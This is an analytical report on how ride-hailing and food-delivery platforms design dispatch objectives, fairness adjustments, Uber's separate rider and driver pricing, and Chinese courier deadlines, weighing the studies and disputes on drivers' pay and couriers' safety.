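Drivers would welcome a one percent rise in total income if they all shared it, but an average can't show whether they did. The tests were also too short to show how many new drivers higher earnings would attract. If many joined, each driver might keep only part of the gain.

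### Changing only the objective

Companies usually test improved software as a package, but simulations can isolate the effect of the objective by keeping the city, drivers and requests the same.

*Learn to Earn* (Chaudhari, Byers and Terzi, 2020) simulated a day of New York taxi trips from 2015. The software told idle drivers whether to wait or move to another part of the city, and passengers then took any free taxi nearby instead of being assigned one. One version maximised drivers' total earnings after costs such as fuel, and the other maximised the number of passengers served.

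When the software maximised the number of passengers served, drivers could earn over $1 less per ride, probably because serving a few more people took them to places where they struggled to find good trips. In the main simulation, 5,000 drivers served about 95% of 232,000 requests and earned up to $535 each, or roughly $12 a ride, so a dollar is about 8% of their earnings. The difference shrank as the number of drivers grew but did not disappear. A company that promises riders a car whenever they want one may therefore be providing part of that reliability at drivers' expense.

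Raman, Shah and Dickerson (2021), in *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*, compared four objectives for a service in which strangers share a vehicle. They also used New York taxi data, and ran the simulation with different numbers of drivers. The objectives were:

- the number of requests served;
- drivers' total income;
- total income minus a penalty for unequal service between neighbourhoods;
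- total income minus a penalty for unequal income between drivers.

With 50 drivers, the penalty for unequal driver income also got trips for the most riders, both overall and in the worst-served neighbourhood. Raman and colleagues think this is because drivers took shorter, cheaper trips, which left them time for more trips. With 200 drivers, there were not enough short trips for all of them, and the most riders got trips when the system only maximised requests.

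The lowest earners made no more under any other objective than when the software maximised requests. With 200 drivers, the penalty for unequal income narrowed the gap by reducing everyone's pay. Maximising requests also produced more total income than aiming directly at income. This appears to conflict with Chaudhari and colleagues' findings, but their simulation measured earnings per ride in ordinary taxis, while this one measured total income when passengers could share. The pooling software could also only estimate the future effects of its choices, so aiming at income did not guarantee the highest income.

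Raman and colleagues therefore tried leaving dispatch unchanged and redistributing the money afterwards. Each driver keeps a fixed share of the day's income, and the rest goes into a pool for drivers who earned less than they contributed. They measure a driver's contribution with the *Shapley value*, the income a driver adds to a group, averaged over every order in which the group could have formed.

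In a simple example, three drivers are available for two trips, worth $10 and $5. The first driver can reach only the $10 trip, the third can reach only the $5 trip, and the second can reach either. One driver will get nothing, but the Shapley values of the first, second and third drivers are $5.83, $5.83 and $3.33, because each could have been useful if another had been absent. In the simulation, when drivers kept between 50% and 90% of their income, most ended up with close to their Shapley value. At 90%, a driver who doubled their contribution would still take home about 80% more, so drivers still had a reason to work harder. The scheme doesn't increase total pay, and drivers who expect to do well might leave for a platform without it.

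### Equal pay over what period?

A single batch is a poor test of fairness because one driver has to get the £6 trip. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, describes a method by Sühr and colleagues that aims to distribute income fairly over many matches, in proportion to the time each driver has been active.

Accounting for active time can reverse the answer in the earlier example. If D1 took nine hours to earn £90 and D2 took two hours to earn £40, D1 earned £10 an hour and D2 £20. Giving D2 the £20 trip would bring their daily totals closer together but push their hourly earnings further apart. A rule based on hourly earnings would give that trip to D1, and this assignment also has the shorter pickups.

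Sühr and colleagues tested their method on data from 1,462 drivers in an Asian city. When they optimised for drivers and riders together, incomes became more equal and riders waited less, because drivers happened to end up in better positions for later requests. *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality* (2019) also reports a simulation in which a fairer rule did not lower average income and sometimes raised it. Fairness between drivers evidently does not always involve the trade-off that Raman and colleagues found.

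Kumar and colleagues show how a company could add fairness without retraining its software. They increase a match's score if the driver has earned less than average and reduce it if the driver has earned more. The adjustment is:

δ × (average income − driver's income) × value of the trip

Incomes are expressed as fractions of the highest earner's income, and δ sets how much fairness counts. In the example, D1's income is 1, D2's is 0.44 and the average is 0.72. The adjustment favours the 11-minute assignment by about 3.9δ and penalises the 7-minute assignment by the same amount. If the software otherwise minimises pickup minutes, it chooses the fairer 11-minute assignment only when δ is above about 0.51, because the adjustment must outweigh the four extra minutes. The company can change δ from one moment to the next.

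A similar term favours requests for journeys that the platform has tended to neglect, such as those from one particular suburb to another. In simulations, the best version produced fairer results than Raman and colleagues' approach and served nearly as many riders as software that ignored fairness. Kumar and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, their method raises the income of the driver who has earned least. The pooling study's failure to help the lowest earners may therefore come from its particular objectives rather than any general limit.

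Whether drivers' earnings are equal also depends on the period measured. *Long-term Fairness in Ride-Hailing Platform* (Kang, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three drivers have earned the same amount after two rounds of trips but not after the third, because the software did not forecast later requests. The paper proposes forecasting demand and equalising income over a week, citing research that drivers care more about weekly earnings than daily ones.

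A fairness term in the dispatcher can matter even if good and bad luck eventually even out. In the 2019 simulation, income differences would eventually disappear, but this could take a long time, which is little help to a driver with rent due that week. Luck also wouldn't even out for a driver who always worked in a neighbourhood that the software served badly.

### Unpaid time and traffic

In slides about its marketplace, Uber (2018) divided a driver's hour into idle time, driving to the pickup and the trip itself, and labelled part of it "Not Earning". Dispatch objectives partly account for this time, because minimising riders' waits also reduces the driving before each trip, and Uber's learned values steer drivers away from places where they would sit idle. But a value of zero for idle time means only that the driver earns nothing, and leaves out the fuel they use and what else they could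 have done with the hour.

If a third driver, D3, logs on one minute away from R2 and far from R1, the software can send D1 to R1 and D3 to R2, which cuts the total pickup time from 7 minutes to 3. D2 gets no trip. The pickup objective doesn't include D2's empty hour, so this scores as a large improvement. Having more drivers waiting can only improve the score on an objective like this or leave it unchanged, though dispatch software doesn't decide how many log on.

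The three companies' published test results don't show how many minutes of each hour drivers spent unpaid. Chaudhari and colleagues provide indirect evidence from a simulation in which about 5,000 drivers could serve over 93% of New York's taxi demand, at a time when the city had over 13,500 licensed cabs. This suggests that real taxis spent a great deal of time empty, but it gives only a weak estimate of how much, because the simulated drivers never took a break and not every real cab was on the road at once.

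Traffic mostly harms people outside the transaction, such as bus passengers stuck behind a line of cars. Better matching can reduce it, as in the first example, where batching saves four minutes of empty driving. But a more reliable service also attracts more trips, and Lyft counts the millions of additional rides each year as a success. A ride that replaces a trip in the rider's own car adds little traffic beyond the drive to the pickup, but one that replaces a walk or a bus ride adds the whole trip.

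Azagirre and colleagues put ride-hailing at about 1.5% of the distance non-commercial vehicles travel in the United States, so its effect on national traffic is probably small. The effect could be much larger in a crowded city centre, where one more car delays many others. Even there, measuring the traffic ride-hailing causes would not show how much of it comes from the dispatch objective.

Switchback tests could help measure that share. If the new dispatch software slowed traffic, a company could look for the difference in its drivers' speeds. A one percent improvement in dispatch would probably have too small an effect to detect in a month, but the effect of a change that added many trips might be detectable.

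### What riders and drivers say they want

Uber justifies its matching on its website by saying that "riders don't like waiting" and that drivers earn more when they have less time between trips. It says that matching saves ten years of people's time every day. Ten years is about 5.3 million minutes, or roughly half a minute per trip if spread over ten million trips.

Even a selfish rider who dislikes waiting should prefer batching. R1 waits longer in the example but could easily be in R2's position tomorrow. Someone with an equal chance of being either rider would wait 3.5 minutes on average with batching and 5.5 without it.

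The argument doesn't work for riders who are always in the worse position, such as those in a suburb that the software avoids. In *HCRide*, Jiang, Yang and Wang (2025) report from their earlier interviews and surveys that passengers strongly want waits to be fair, particularly compared with those of others nearby at the same time. Minimising the total wait doesn't ensure this. The company also can't tell from riders' impatience how it should divide trips between drivers. To learn whether riders would accept the 11-minute assignment, a company would have to ask them whether they would wait longer so that a driver who had earned less could have the better fare.

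The companies don't optimise only for short waits. The main terms in the formulas that Lyft and DiDi have published are fares and future earnings, and in one of DiDi's cities the separate weight on pickup distance was almost zero. Riders' impatience alone doesn't justify an earnings objective, though the companies may still be right that efficient matching helps everyone.

Drivers told the same researchers that they preferred certain areas at certain times, such as near their homes, at airports or in the city centre, and that the software often sent them elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues built a dispatcher, HCRide, to account for this. It is designed to make waits shorter and more equal while keeping the share of trips that go against drivers' preferences below a limit, so driver preference is something like a guardrail metric.

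In simulations using 1.07 million trips by 1,200 vehicles in Shenzhen, China, software that only minimised waiting went against the driver's preferences on 18.2% of trips. HCRide reduced this to 14.7%, just under the limit of 15%, and also shortened the average wait by 5.5%. HCRide had an advantage, however, because it planned ahead and the simpler software did not.

HCRide infers drivers' preferences from their behaviour, although drivers had described them in words. It treats an area as preferred if the driver has often been there, and as acceptable if it is close enough to a preferred one. But a driver's past locations depend partly on where the platform sent them. If the old software kept sending someone to the airport, HCRide could classify the airport as a preferred area and send them there again. Its definition of fairness has a related weakness, since it counts longer waits as fair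 in areas where few drivers prefer to work.

Refusals are another sign of what drivers want. Airport drivers often turn down trips with low fares, taking about ten seconds each, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *A Matching Mechanism to Reduce Uber/Lyft Customer Wait, Improve Revenue*. If the first twelve drivers in the queue refuse, the rider waits about two minutes before anyone accepts. A driver who has queued for an hour may refuse a fare they would gladly take in the city centre, because accepting it means losing their place, so these refusals don't show that drivers dislike short trips in general.

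Uber lets drivers state one preference directly by setting a destination, such as home, and asking for trips in that direction. Its website mentions no similar setting for a driver who would accept a lower average income in return for a steadier one.

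## Uber's variable fares and driver pay

A driver's income depends on which trips the software assigns and how Uber splits each fare. Uber used to keep a fixed share of the fare. In Britain this was 20%, later 25%, and fares depended only on time and distance. Uber now calculates the rider's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, so its *take rate*, the share of the rider's payment that it keeps, can vary from trip to trip.

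### Two prices for one trip

In the United States, Uber calls the system "upfront fares", and it had reached 24 cities when The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* described it in 2022. In Britain, Uber announced "dynamic pricing" in London in February 2023 and extended it to the whole country by that summer, according to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, a University of Oxford study by Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025). Uber says American drivers' pay depends on base fares, the expected length and duration of the trip, demand at the destination and surge pricing, but it did not tell The Markup whether this list was complete.

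At invented rates of £1.50 a mile and 35p a minute, the time-and-distance fare for a trip of 6 miles and 20 minutes is £9 + £7 = £16.

| | Rider pays | Driver gets | Uber keeps | Take rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed commission, ordinary demand | £16 | £12 | £4 | 25% |
| Fixed commission, busy period | £24 | £18 | £6 | 25% |
| Separate prices, busy period | £24 | £12 | £12 | 50% |
| Separate prices, low offer to driver | £16 | £10 | £6 | 38% |
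| Separate prices, low price for rider | £11 | £12 | −£1 | −9% |

Under a fixed commission, Uber can earn more from a trip only by raising the fare, which also raises the driver's pay. If it sets the fare and the driver's pay separately, it can also earn more by paying the driver less.

Uber has not published the objective behind its offers to drivers. If it simply wanted to earn as much as possible from each request, its software would choose the offer that maximises:

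expected margin = chance that the driver accepts × (rider's price − driver's pay)

Suppose the rider pays £16, and a driver has a 95% chance of accepting £12 and an 80% chance of accepting £10. The expected margins are £3.80 and £4.80, so the software offers £10. A choosier driver, who accepts £10 only half the time, is offered £12, because the expected margin on the lower offer is only £3. The drivers' rent and fuel costs aren't in the formula and affect the offer only if they change the chance of acceptance.

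Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch told The Markup that an algorithm could learn the lowest rate a driver will take, but that there was no evidence Uber was doing this. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors in February 2024 that the focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This could describe personalised pay, or mainly matching drivers with trips they like. Uber denies personalising fares, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*.

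### What drivers had asked for

Uber presented upfront fares as something drivers wanted. Before the change, most American drivers learned the fare and destination only after accepting a trip, and they had asked to see both beforehand. Harry Hartfield, an Uber spokesman, said the change gave them "more control and choice". He pointed The Markup to the comments under a company video and said most came from drivers who wanted the feature in more places.

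Drivers had asked for information, however, and Uber could have shown them the fare and destination while still basing pay on time and distance. Praise for the whole package doesn't show that drivers wanted the new pay formula, and some commenters objected to earning less on long trips. Hartfield confirmed that long trips would pay less but said short ones should pay more. He also said Uber had seen no effect on earnings in cities where the pilot had run for over six months.

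Sam Vance, a driver in Columbus, Ohio, earned $90 for a five-hour round trip to Cleveland that he said would once have paid at least $140. One long trip can't show whether better-paid short trips made up the difference. Vance had accepted the trip in haste because a companion feature, Trip Radar, offered each trip to several drivers at once and gave it to whoever tapped first. He usually had a second or two to decide, so his acceptance is poor evidence that he thought the trip was worthwhile.

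Uber has treated accepting a trip as agreeing to its fare. A British driver who complained told Oxford researchers that Uber had replied, "you saw the upfront price, you took it, that means you accept it". Uber's argument relies on revealed preference, but the driver's only alternative was to wait unpaid for another trip.

Uber said it introduced variable commissions in Britain to match the supply of drivers to demand more closely, according to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a web page campaigning against the system. This reason has some merit. In the last row of the table, a rider who will pay only £11 gets a trip. A 25% commission would leave £8.25 for the driver, and perhaps no driver would accept that.

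### What 258 drivers' records show

British drivers can't see what a rider paid, and Uber forbids them to ask. But data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, requested this data on drivers' behalf, and 258 drivers shared theirs with Binns and colleagues. These records covered about 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. Each reply contained around 40 files with no common trip number, so the researchers had to match fares to payments using the recorded times.

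The study calculates hourly pay in two ways. One counts all the time drivers are logged in and available, which an employment tribunal ruled was working time in a decision later upheld by the UK Supreme Court. The other uses Uber's definition, which counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one. The figures are adjusted for inflation and don't deduct drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

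| Average pay per hour | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Time driving to or carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the first row by the second implies that drivers spent about 60% of their working time on jobs before the change and 53% after it. If they had stayed at 60%, pay would have fallen only to about £21.50 an hour, so roughly four-fifths of the fall came from extra waiting. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. Higher prices may have increased waiting by putting riders off, but new drivers would also increase it, and drivers at the researchers' workshop spoke of 10,000 newcomers. Worker Info Exchange wants Uber to pay for all working time, which would give the company a financial reason to reduce waiting.

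Uber's median take rate rose from 25% to 29%. On some trips it exceeded 50%, while on others Uber paid the driver more than the rider had paid. The mean stayed at 25%, which supports Uber's claim that its share has been stable. But the mean counts every trip equally, so Uber can keep more than 25% of the total money if it takes a larger percentage of higher fares. Binns and colleagues found that the higher take rates were concentrated on those fares. For example, if Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare, its mean take rate is 25%, but it keeps £13 of the £40, or 32.5%.

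The paper also estimates that the amount Uber keeps for each hour a driver spends on jobs rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 after the change. Dynamic pricing probably doesn't explain the whole increase. According to the paper, Uber's commission was still 20% in 2020, and the paper doesn't mention adjusting these amounts for inflation.

Reuben Binns went further in the University of Oxford's *Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025), saying that "the more the customer pays, the less the driver actually earns per minute". The evidence for this is weaker, because the paper's chart groups trips by take rate, which is Uber's share of the fare. Suppose riders pay either £20 or £30, drivers get either £12 or £18, and all four combinations are equally common. Uber's share is largest when the rider pays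 £30 and the driver gets £12, and smallest when the rider pays £20 and the driver gets £18. Grouping these trips by take rate would make high fares appear to go with low pay, even though the two are unrelated in this example. Even if fares and pay were unrelated, drivers would still have lost something, because under the old commission they got most of any price rise.

Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The paper also shows that the two groups had similar pay beforehand and then diverged, but this adds little because the researchers had sorted the drivers by how their pay changed.

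To test whether pay had become harder to predict, the researchers trained a model on one year's trips, using over 60 details such as distance and time of day, and tested it on another year. A model trained on 2021 explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022. One trained on 2022 predicted pay in 2023 far less accurately than guessing the average every time. Drivers who relied on recent experience may have had as much trouble predicting their pay, though perhaps only briefly, since a model trained on 2023 explained 89% of the variation in 2024. But a model trained on 2017 also did well on 2023 and 2024, so the old patterns had not disappeared. Uber changed how it recorded fares in February 2022, which may have contributed to the 2022 model's failure.

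That change also left the researchers without usable take rates for the year before dynamic pricing. The campaigners say Uber had already made its commission variable in 2022. If so, the new system was already in place for part of the "before" year in the pay comparison.

The 258 drivers are a small fraction of Uber's roughly 100,000 in Britain, and drivers who ask a campaign group to obtain their data may be unhappier with Uber than most. Binns and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. The university was less careful in its summary, writing that dynamic pricing "has led to" lower earnings.

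TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reports that Uber said it did not recognise the study's figures. Uber said its British drivers had taken home over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier, and that they receive a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber earned. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more drivers join or drivers work longer, so the £1 billion figure doesn't refute the study.

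### How much does Uber keep in America?

Len Sherman, an adjunct professor at Columbia Business School, examined 24,532 trips by a single American driver in a 2025 study. Uber's take rate rose from about 32% when upfront pricing began to over 42% by the end of 2024, according to *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Take Rates* (2025) by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group.

The large number of trips makes the result precise for that driver. Even if take rates typically varied by 20 percentage points from trip to trip, chance would usually move an average over 10,000 trips by only about 0.2 points. But one driver's trips can't show what happened to other drivers, and the driver's habits may also have changed. Slee (2024), in *Algorithmic "upfront" pricing*, found that Chicago riders paid more for airport pickups than time and distance would predict. If drivers don't share in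 that premium, a driver who started working at the airport would see Uber's take rate rise even if Uber had changed nothing.

Sherman followed this with a study of about 50,000 trips by three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa. Business Insider's *Uber's Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) reports that Uber's share rose from no more than 20% about ten years earlier to more than 50% in some cities in 2026. The similar pattern in three cities makes one driver's habits a less likely explanation, but the drivers were volunteers who used the same earnings app, not a random sample. Riders' fares and drivers' pay began to diverge in 2019, when Uber cut driver pay, so upfront pricing can't be the whole cause.

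Uber calls Sherman's estimates misleading and says it kept an average of 21% of each fare in the third quarter of 2025. They disagree partly about what to count. On one of Vance's trips, the rider paid $22. Vance got $6, Uber got $9, and the rest went to airport fees and sales tax. Uber kept 41% of the total, or 60% excluding the fees and tax. Hartfield said Vance's trips were not necessarily representative.

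The definition of the take rate matters even more in a pay statement reproduced in NELP's *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025). Uber put its share at 17% and the driver's at 45%, and attributed the remaining 38% to taxes and "operational expenses". A take rate of 55%, which counts everything the driver didn't get, would be too high because it includes taxes, which are not Uber's income. But Uber's figure is probably too low, because it deducts the company's running costs from its share without deducting fuel or insurance from the driver's.

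Larger collections of drivers' data give results between Uber's figure and Sherman's. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) gathered data on 76,625 rides by 45 drivers from 2017 to 2024 and found an average take rate of 30%. *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), an analysis of drivers' tax records covering 1.4 million trips, put the rate in Seattle at 35% and found that the amount Uber kept per trip rose from $4.69 in 2019 to $13.06 in 2024. Uber blames Seattle's high fares on the city's minimum pay rules for drivers, but those rules can't directly explain an increase in the part of the fare that drivers don't get.

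### A comparison group, and what Uber could publish

Comparing drivers already on the new pay system with drivers not yet on it better isolates the system's effect. *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2025) makes this comparison for Uber's 2022 change in the United States. In its preliminary results, average pay per trip fell and became more unequal between drivers, but drivers also waited less and passengers paid lower fares.

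Shorter waits could cancel out lower pay per trip. A driver who earns $12 for a 20-minute job and then waits 10 minutes makes $24 an hour. If pay falls by 10% to $10.80 and the wait falls to 7 minutes, the driver still makes $24 an hour, but drives more of that hour and spends more on fuel. The British drivers waited longer after their change, so either pricing affected waits differently in the two countries or something else lengthened the British waits.

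Uber could settle much of this by publishing hourly pay, including waiting time, for all drivers in cities that switched early and in cities that switched later, and by showing the rider's price beside the driver's pay for every trip. It said the American pilot had no effect on earnings, which implies that it compared drivers' pay, but it gave The Markup no figures. The weekly average that British drivers now see doesn't break down individual trips, and Uber subtracts riders' discounts and some fees before calculating its share. Chicago publishes riders' fares but not drivers' pay, so outsiders can't work out the take rate from the city's data.

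Colorado's Senate Bill 24-75, a law influenced by the *FairFare* project, requires platforms to tell drivers a trip's fare, distance and direction before they accept it. This information helps drivers choose between trips, but it would not show whether Uber offers some drivers less than others for the same work. Dubal (2023) criticises that practice in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*. Drivers have put their phones side by side and seen different offers for what appeared to be the same ride.

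### Disputes in 2026

Consumer Reports ran a similar test on riders' prices in 2026. It had 174 volunteers check prices on more than 40 Uber and Lyft routes, and the volunteers checked each route at nearly the same time. On the 30 routes tested remotely, the median gap between the highest and lowest prices was 42.4%. Uber replied in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that these were different trips, and that their prices differed because of real-time changes in market conditions, "not personalization".

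The gap between the highest and lowest of many prices also exaggerates how much prices differ between two typical riders. Repeating the test with the same people could show whether momentary conditions explain the differences, as Uber says. If they do, different people should get the high prices each time, whereas under personalised pricing the same people would keep getting them. Drivers could repeat their phone comparisons in the same way.

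In the United States, Senator Lee's office has asked whether ride-hailing companies have separated riders' fares from drivers' pay, and a House committee has asked Uber and Lyft for information about using AI and consumer data to tailor prices to individuals.

Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports that Worker Info Exchange International has filed a collective action in Amsterdam, where Uber's Dutch company is based, to recover money for drivers in Britain and six other countries. The organisation claims that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021.

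In the Oxford data, hourly pay fell by £3.14, so a driver working about 32 hours a week would lose £5,300 in a year. The claimed amount is therefore plausible for someone driving nearly full-time. But most of the fall came from longer waits, so the claim may depend on whether the new pricing caused those waits or Uber had more drivers.

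## Food delivery in China: the promised delivery time as a target

Uber's drivers in Britain lost income mainly by waiting between trips. A food courier also has to wait during a job, at the restaurant and at the customer's lift, while the time promised to the customer runs out. Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me dominate food delivery in China. In *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*, Sheehan and Du (2022) put their combined market share at almost 98% and describe fierce competition on low fees and fast delivery. Both companies told customers when to expect their food and gave couriers a deadline, so the promised delivery time became the courier's target.

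### Bundles, scores and deadlines

*Meituan's Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World's Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Meituan engineers, describes how the company assigns more than 60 million orders a day. Meituan matches orders to couriers in batches, as the ride-hailing companies do with their trips, and runs a batch for a whole city every 30 seconds. But a courier can carry several orders at once, sometimes five at lunchtime, so the software first predicts the route each courier would take with the new order added, based on the routes couriers have followed in the past.

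The software then scores each possible match. A "time score" measures how far past the promised time the order would arrive, and a "distance score" measures how much farther the courier would have to travel. The software looks for the assignments with the best total score. It can't check every bundle in the ten seconds available, so it assigns the orders over several rounds, matching each courier with at most one order per round.

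Suppose courier A could take a new order with a 0.5 km detour but would deliver it three minutes late, while courier B would travel an extra 2 km and deliver it on time. The order goes to the courier with the lower penalty. If each extra kilometre adds 1 point and each late minute adds 0.4, A's penalty is 1.7 points and B's is 2, so A gets the order. If each late minute adds 0.6 points instead, A's penalty rises to 2.3 and B gets the order.

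Meituan changes such weights during the day. For each city and period, it sets a target for every objective by averaging past results and adding an offset that managers can adjust. It then blends each objective's old weight with its current shortfall from the target, so the weight rises if the shortfall is larger than the old weight and falls if it is smaller:

new weight = γ × shortfall + (1 − γ) × old weight

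Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight reacts. If γ is 0.5, an old weight on lateness of 0.4 and a shortfall of 0.8 give a new weight of 0.6, and the order goes to B. In tests in five cities, this method raised the share of orders delivered on time by 0.33 percentage points and cut the average distance travelled by 0.92%. Liang and colleagues write that couriers want decent wages in "a safe and stable environment", but the scores they give as examples cover only lateness and distance.

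The promised time depends on a forecast of how long an order will take from purchase to delivery. *STTM* (2024), a paper on forecasting in food delivery, cites a neural network that Ele.me uses for this and a Meituan method for predicting how long a restaurant will take to prepare a meal. Forecasts like these help customers plan, but if the company also penalises couriers for missing the forecast time, a forecast that is too short costs the couriers money.

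The penalties drew wide attention in September 2020, when the magazine Renwu published Lai's six-month investigation, *外卖骑手，困在系统里* ("Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System"). Gig couriers lost half their fee for an order if they were one second late. A Meituan courier in Hunan said that couriers whose on-time rate fell below 98% lost 0.1 yuan on every order. Under that rule, someone delivering 1,000 orders a month could be late 20 times without penalty, but the twenty-first late order would cost 100 yuan. Sharp thresholds like these make running a red light most tempting when only a few seconds remain.

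### When hurried trips set the next deadline

Critics argue that couriers' efforts to meet their deadlines made later deadlines tighter. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Lai that couriers who hurry supply the platform with more "short-duration data". An algorithm trained on this data then shortens the deadlines again because couriers appear to have become faster.

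An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a delivery takes 38 minutes if the courier obeys traffic rules and at least 30 minutes if they don't. Couriers aim to arrive four minutes before the deadline, in case a lift is slow. The company sets each new deadline two minutes above the average time it just recorded.

| Round | Deadline (minutes) | Average recorded time | Minutes saved by breaking traffic rules |
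|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 38 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 36 | 2 |
| 3 | 38 | 34 | 4 |
| 4 | 36 | 32 | 6 |
| 5 | 34 | 30 | 8 |
| 6 | 32 | 30 | 8 |

The deadline tightens because couriers aim to arrive four minutes early, and the company adds only two minutes to their recorded time when it sets the next deadline. From the fourth round on, a courier who obeys the traffic rules is late. The deadline stops falling at 32 minutes only because couriers can't ride any faster. If the company records the delivery times but not the red lights couriers ran, the model will learn to predict 30 minutes for this trip.

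There is good evidence that deadlines fell. A former manager of a Meituan delivery station told Lai that the company had sent three notices to speed up between 2016 and 2019. The longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. An Ele.me courier in Beijing saw the limit for two kilometres drop from 32 minutes to 30 in October 2019. Couriers also admitted breaking traffic rules to keep up. One in Shanghai rode against the traffic on almost every order to save five minutes, and another estimated that obeying the rules would halve their daily deliveries.

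There is much less evidence that hurried trips caused the next cut in the promised time. Sun had interviewed nearly a hundred couriers and spoken to some programmers, but Lai's article contains no platform data showing that faster trips led to a shorter deadline. The companies' algorithm teams refused to discuss the system. Caixin Global (2020) also described a "vicious cycle", but its article was prompted by the same investigation. The closest parallel in Meituan's published work is the use of past averages to set dispatch targets. However, Liang and colleagues say these targets adjust the weights in the matching score, and don't describe using them to set deadlines.

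The deadlines could also have fallen for other reasons. The notices to speed up suggest that managers ordered at least some of the cuts, and a drop of 15 minutes in a year looks more like a decision than a model's gradual adjustment. Better dispatch can shorten deliveries without anyone riding faster. Liang and colleagues report that average delivery time has fallen by 20.96% since Meituan introduced its current system in 2019, and the distance travelled per order by 23.77%. Most of the cuts Lai describes came before then, but earlier improvements in dispatch may have had a similar effect.

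The right remedy depends on what caused the cuts. If managers ordered them, they can simply reverse them. If the company bases its estimates on data from hurried trips, longer deadlines will shrink again unless it also changes how it calculates them.

### Who bears the cost of a late order

Accident figures show that delivery work was dangerous, but not how much of the danger came from the deadlines. Sina's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reports that parcel and food couriers in Shanghai were involved in 117 road accidents in 2017, which killed nine people and injured 134. For the first half of 2019, Caixin Global reports 325 accidents, five deaths and 324 injuries, with Ele.me and Meituan couriers each involved in about a third of the accidents.

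At an annual rate, accidents rose more than fivefold between the two periods, but deaths rose only from nine to ten. A growing number of couriers could explain some of the rise in accidents. Police may also have begun recording more minor collisions, since deaths are harder to overlook and hardly increased. The figures don't include accidents per order or per kilometre, which would better measure whether each trip had become more dangerous. Sun told Lai that shorter delivery times were certainly the main cause. The companies could test this by comparing accident rates in cities where they cut the time limits early with rates in cities where they cut them later.

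Some deadlines may have been impossible to meet legally even without a feedback loop. A courier in Guizhou showed Lai a screenshot in which Meituan's navigation directed them against the traffic for nearly two kilometres. A video blogger who worked briefly for Meituan in Beijing found that the app gave walking directions, which ignore one-way traffic, and based the delivery time on the shortest route.

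The companies tried to include waiting at restaurants and lifts in their forecasts. Meituan said it studied how long couriers take to reach different floors. But the courier bears the consequences when a forecast is wrong. One courier waited 40 minutes while a restaurant simmered a soup. In a 74-storey tower in Chongqing, couriers could use only one goods lift, and waited over ten minutes to go up and as long again to come down. At a Beijing hospital, a crowded lift made a courier's next six orders late.

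The interview study *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) describes a partial remedy for delays at restaurants. A courier could report a slow restaurant up to twice, and each report added six minutes to the deadline for that order but not to the deadlines for the courier's other orders. A courier carrying three orders who waited an extra 12 minutes for the first would get 12 more minutes to deliver that order and no extra time for the other two.

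Meituan's dispatch software is designed to avoid such bundles. It simulates many possible cooking times for each restaurant and gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, especially at lunchtime and in bad weather. In tests in nine cities, adjusting this weight automatically raised the on-time rate by 0.27 percentage points. The software doesn't change who pays when an order is late. In 2020, couriers couldn't rate restaurants, although restaurants could rate them, so slow restaurants had little reason to hurry.

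Couriers sometimes injure pedestrians, who have no part in the transaction. In February 2018 a speeding Ele.me courier hit Li Mouqiu, a founder of emergency departments at two Shanghai hospitals. Li died a month later. In another case Lai describes, a Meituan courier on their first day broke a pedestrian's leg, and the delivery station had not yet bought insurance. The station agreed to pay the medical costs only after the victim's employer contacted a senior person at Meituan. An on-time rate doesn't count these injuries, though it may count the deliveries as late.

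### What customers asked for

Liang and colleagues write that "consumers want their food delivered within the promised delivery period". A company can satisfy that wish for reliability by promising a longer time. A desire for speed would better justify short deadlines, but the service itself partly creates customers' impatience. One regular customer in Shanghai told Lai that deliveries used to take about 45 minutes, which he spent watching an episode of a television series. Once they reliably took 26 minutes, he found a wait of just over 30 unbearable and called the courier five times. A platform that judged his preferences by those calls would be measuring an expectation it had created.

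The customer's app could also show an earlier delivery time than the courier's, so a courier could be on time and still seem late to the customer. After one customer complained about a late order, a Meituan courier found that the two times differed by ten minutes. Meituan's helpline told the courier to explain that the earlier time was only an expectation.

Customers' later orders are better evidence of what they value than their complaints are. *Faster deliveries and smarter order assignments for an on-demand meal delivery platform* (Mao et al., 2025) uses records from a Chinese platform to study how early and late deliveries affect whether customers order again. If a late meal drives customers away but an early one hardly brings them back, the company would gain little by promising a shorter time that it struggles to meet. But orders can't show whether customers would accept a longer wait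 to make couriers safer, because the app doesn't show them how much risk a faster delivery involves.
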